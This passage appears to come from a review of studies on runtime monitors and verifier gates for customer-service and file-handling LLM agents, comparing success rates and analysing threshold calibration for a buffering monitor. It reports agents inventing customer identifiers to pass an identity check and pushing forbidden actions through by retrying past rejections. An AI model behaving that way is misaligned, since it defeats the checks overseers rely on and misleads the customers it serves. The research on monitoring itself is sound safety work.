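Even a correct block did not always help. In one task, the agent kept proposing changes that the gate rejected, and it failed all five attempts. The benefit also depended on how much the tools already blocked. In a retail test where they refused most forbidden requests, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues also used the same airline tasks to write the gates and to test them, and did not check whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

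*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. This customer-service study is the source of the low rate of safe completion that Dantas and colleagues report. It used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated airline and retail conversations. The same model planned, acted and checked its own proposed actions under different prompts. After a rejection, it could revise the action, with a limit of three attempts.

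Sah and colleagues found that agents rarely recovered from a block. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of tasks in the simpler setting, and the rate was close to zero in the complex retail tasks. Agents also invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the extra conversation and computation, including 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

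This result supports only limited conclusions about gates. The system carried out the third attempt even if the verifier rejected it too, so the agent could get a forbidden action through by persisting. The study's 94% figure is also ambiguous, because the abstract applies it to unsafe actions and the introduction applies it to conversations in which the verifier intervened. Finally, the low success after a block does not prove that blocking caused the failures, since verifiers may intervene more often in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

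He and colleagues compared results across four models and three groups of tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. AgentSpec's rules raised the success rate in three of the four airline tests, for example from 34% to 50% with GPT-5.4-mini, but lowered it in all four retail tests and all four tests with files and terminals. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, where a language model judges each call, showed the same pattern of gains and losses. The airline gains fit Reddy and colleagues' explanation that gates help most where the tools enforce few rules themselves, although each result comes from a single run.

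An agent also needs to know what to do after the monitor blocks an action. He and colleagues added their monitor to an agent that already had a verified plan, which showed the agent which steps remained open. The share of airline tasks completed, with or without violations, rose from 54% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Errors and policies beyond safety

None of these studies measures how well a monitor enforces a non-safety policy when its judgements can be wrong. Ray's certificate and nearly all the measurements concern safety policies, such as "never follow an instruction hidden in a document" or "never cancel a booking that does not qualify". The exception is the rule in He and colleagues' file tasks that an agent must read back what it writes, but the monitor recognised reads and writes from exact tool names and file paths, so the test did not measure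 the effect of misjudged actions.

The written rule may also be wrong, in which case a monitor that follows it perfectly still enforces the wrong policy. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark where only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

Ray's certificate also does not carry over directly to the buffering monitor. Its proof requires that a stricter threshold never turn a safe episode into an unsafe one. Suppose the monitor always recognises a pay but relies on a score to recognise a confirm, and the program requests

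pay; browse; pay; confirm

The judge wrongly gives the browse a score of 0.8 and gives the real confirm only 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor releases everything, and the output is valid. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, it releases the first pay when it reaches the browse, then holds the second pay and the confirm. The output is pay; browse, which is invalid.

An operator can avoid this by calibrating against a simpler event, in which the judge mistakes at least one action in the episode for a confirm. A stricter threshold never makes this event more likely. If the judge makes no such mistake, the monitor releases a pay only when a real confirm arrives, so the output is valid. Calibration on whole episodes can then limit the risk of an unconfirmed payment to δ, but a strict threshold will also keep more valid purchases in the buffer.

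The recorded episodes must still resemble those of the monitored agent. Buffering has an advantage over blocking in this respect, because an agent that receives "accepted" for every call has no block to react to. The advantage ends when the agent learns from another source, such as a customer's complaint, that a purchase never went through.
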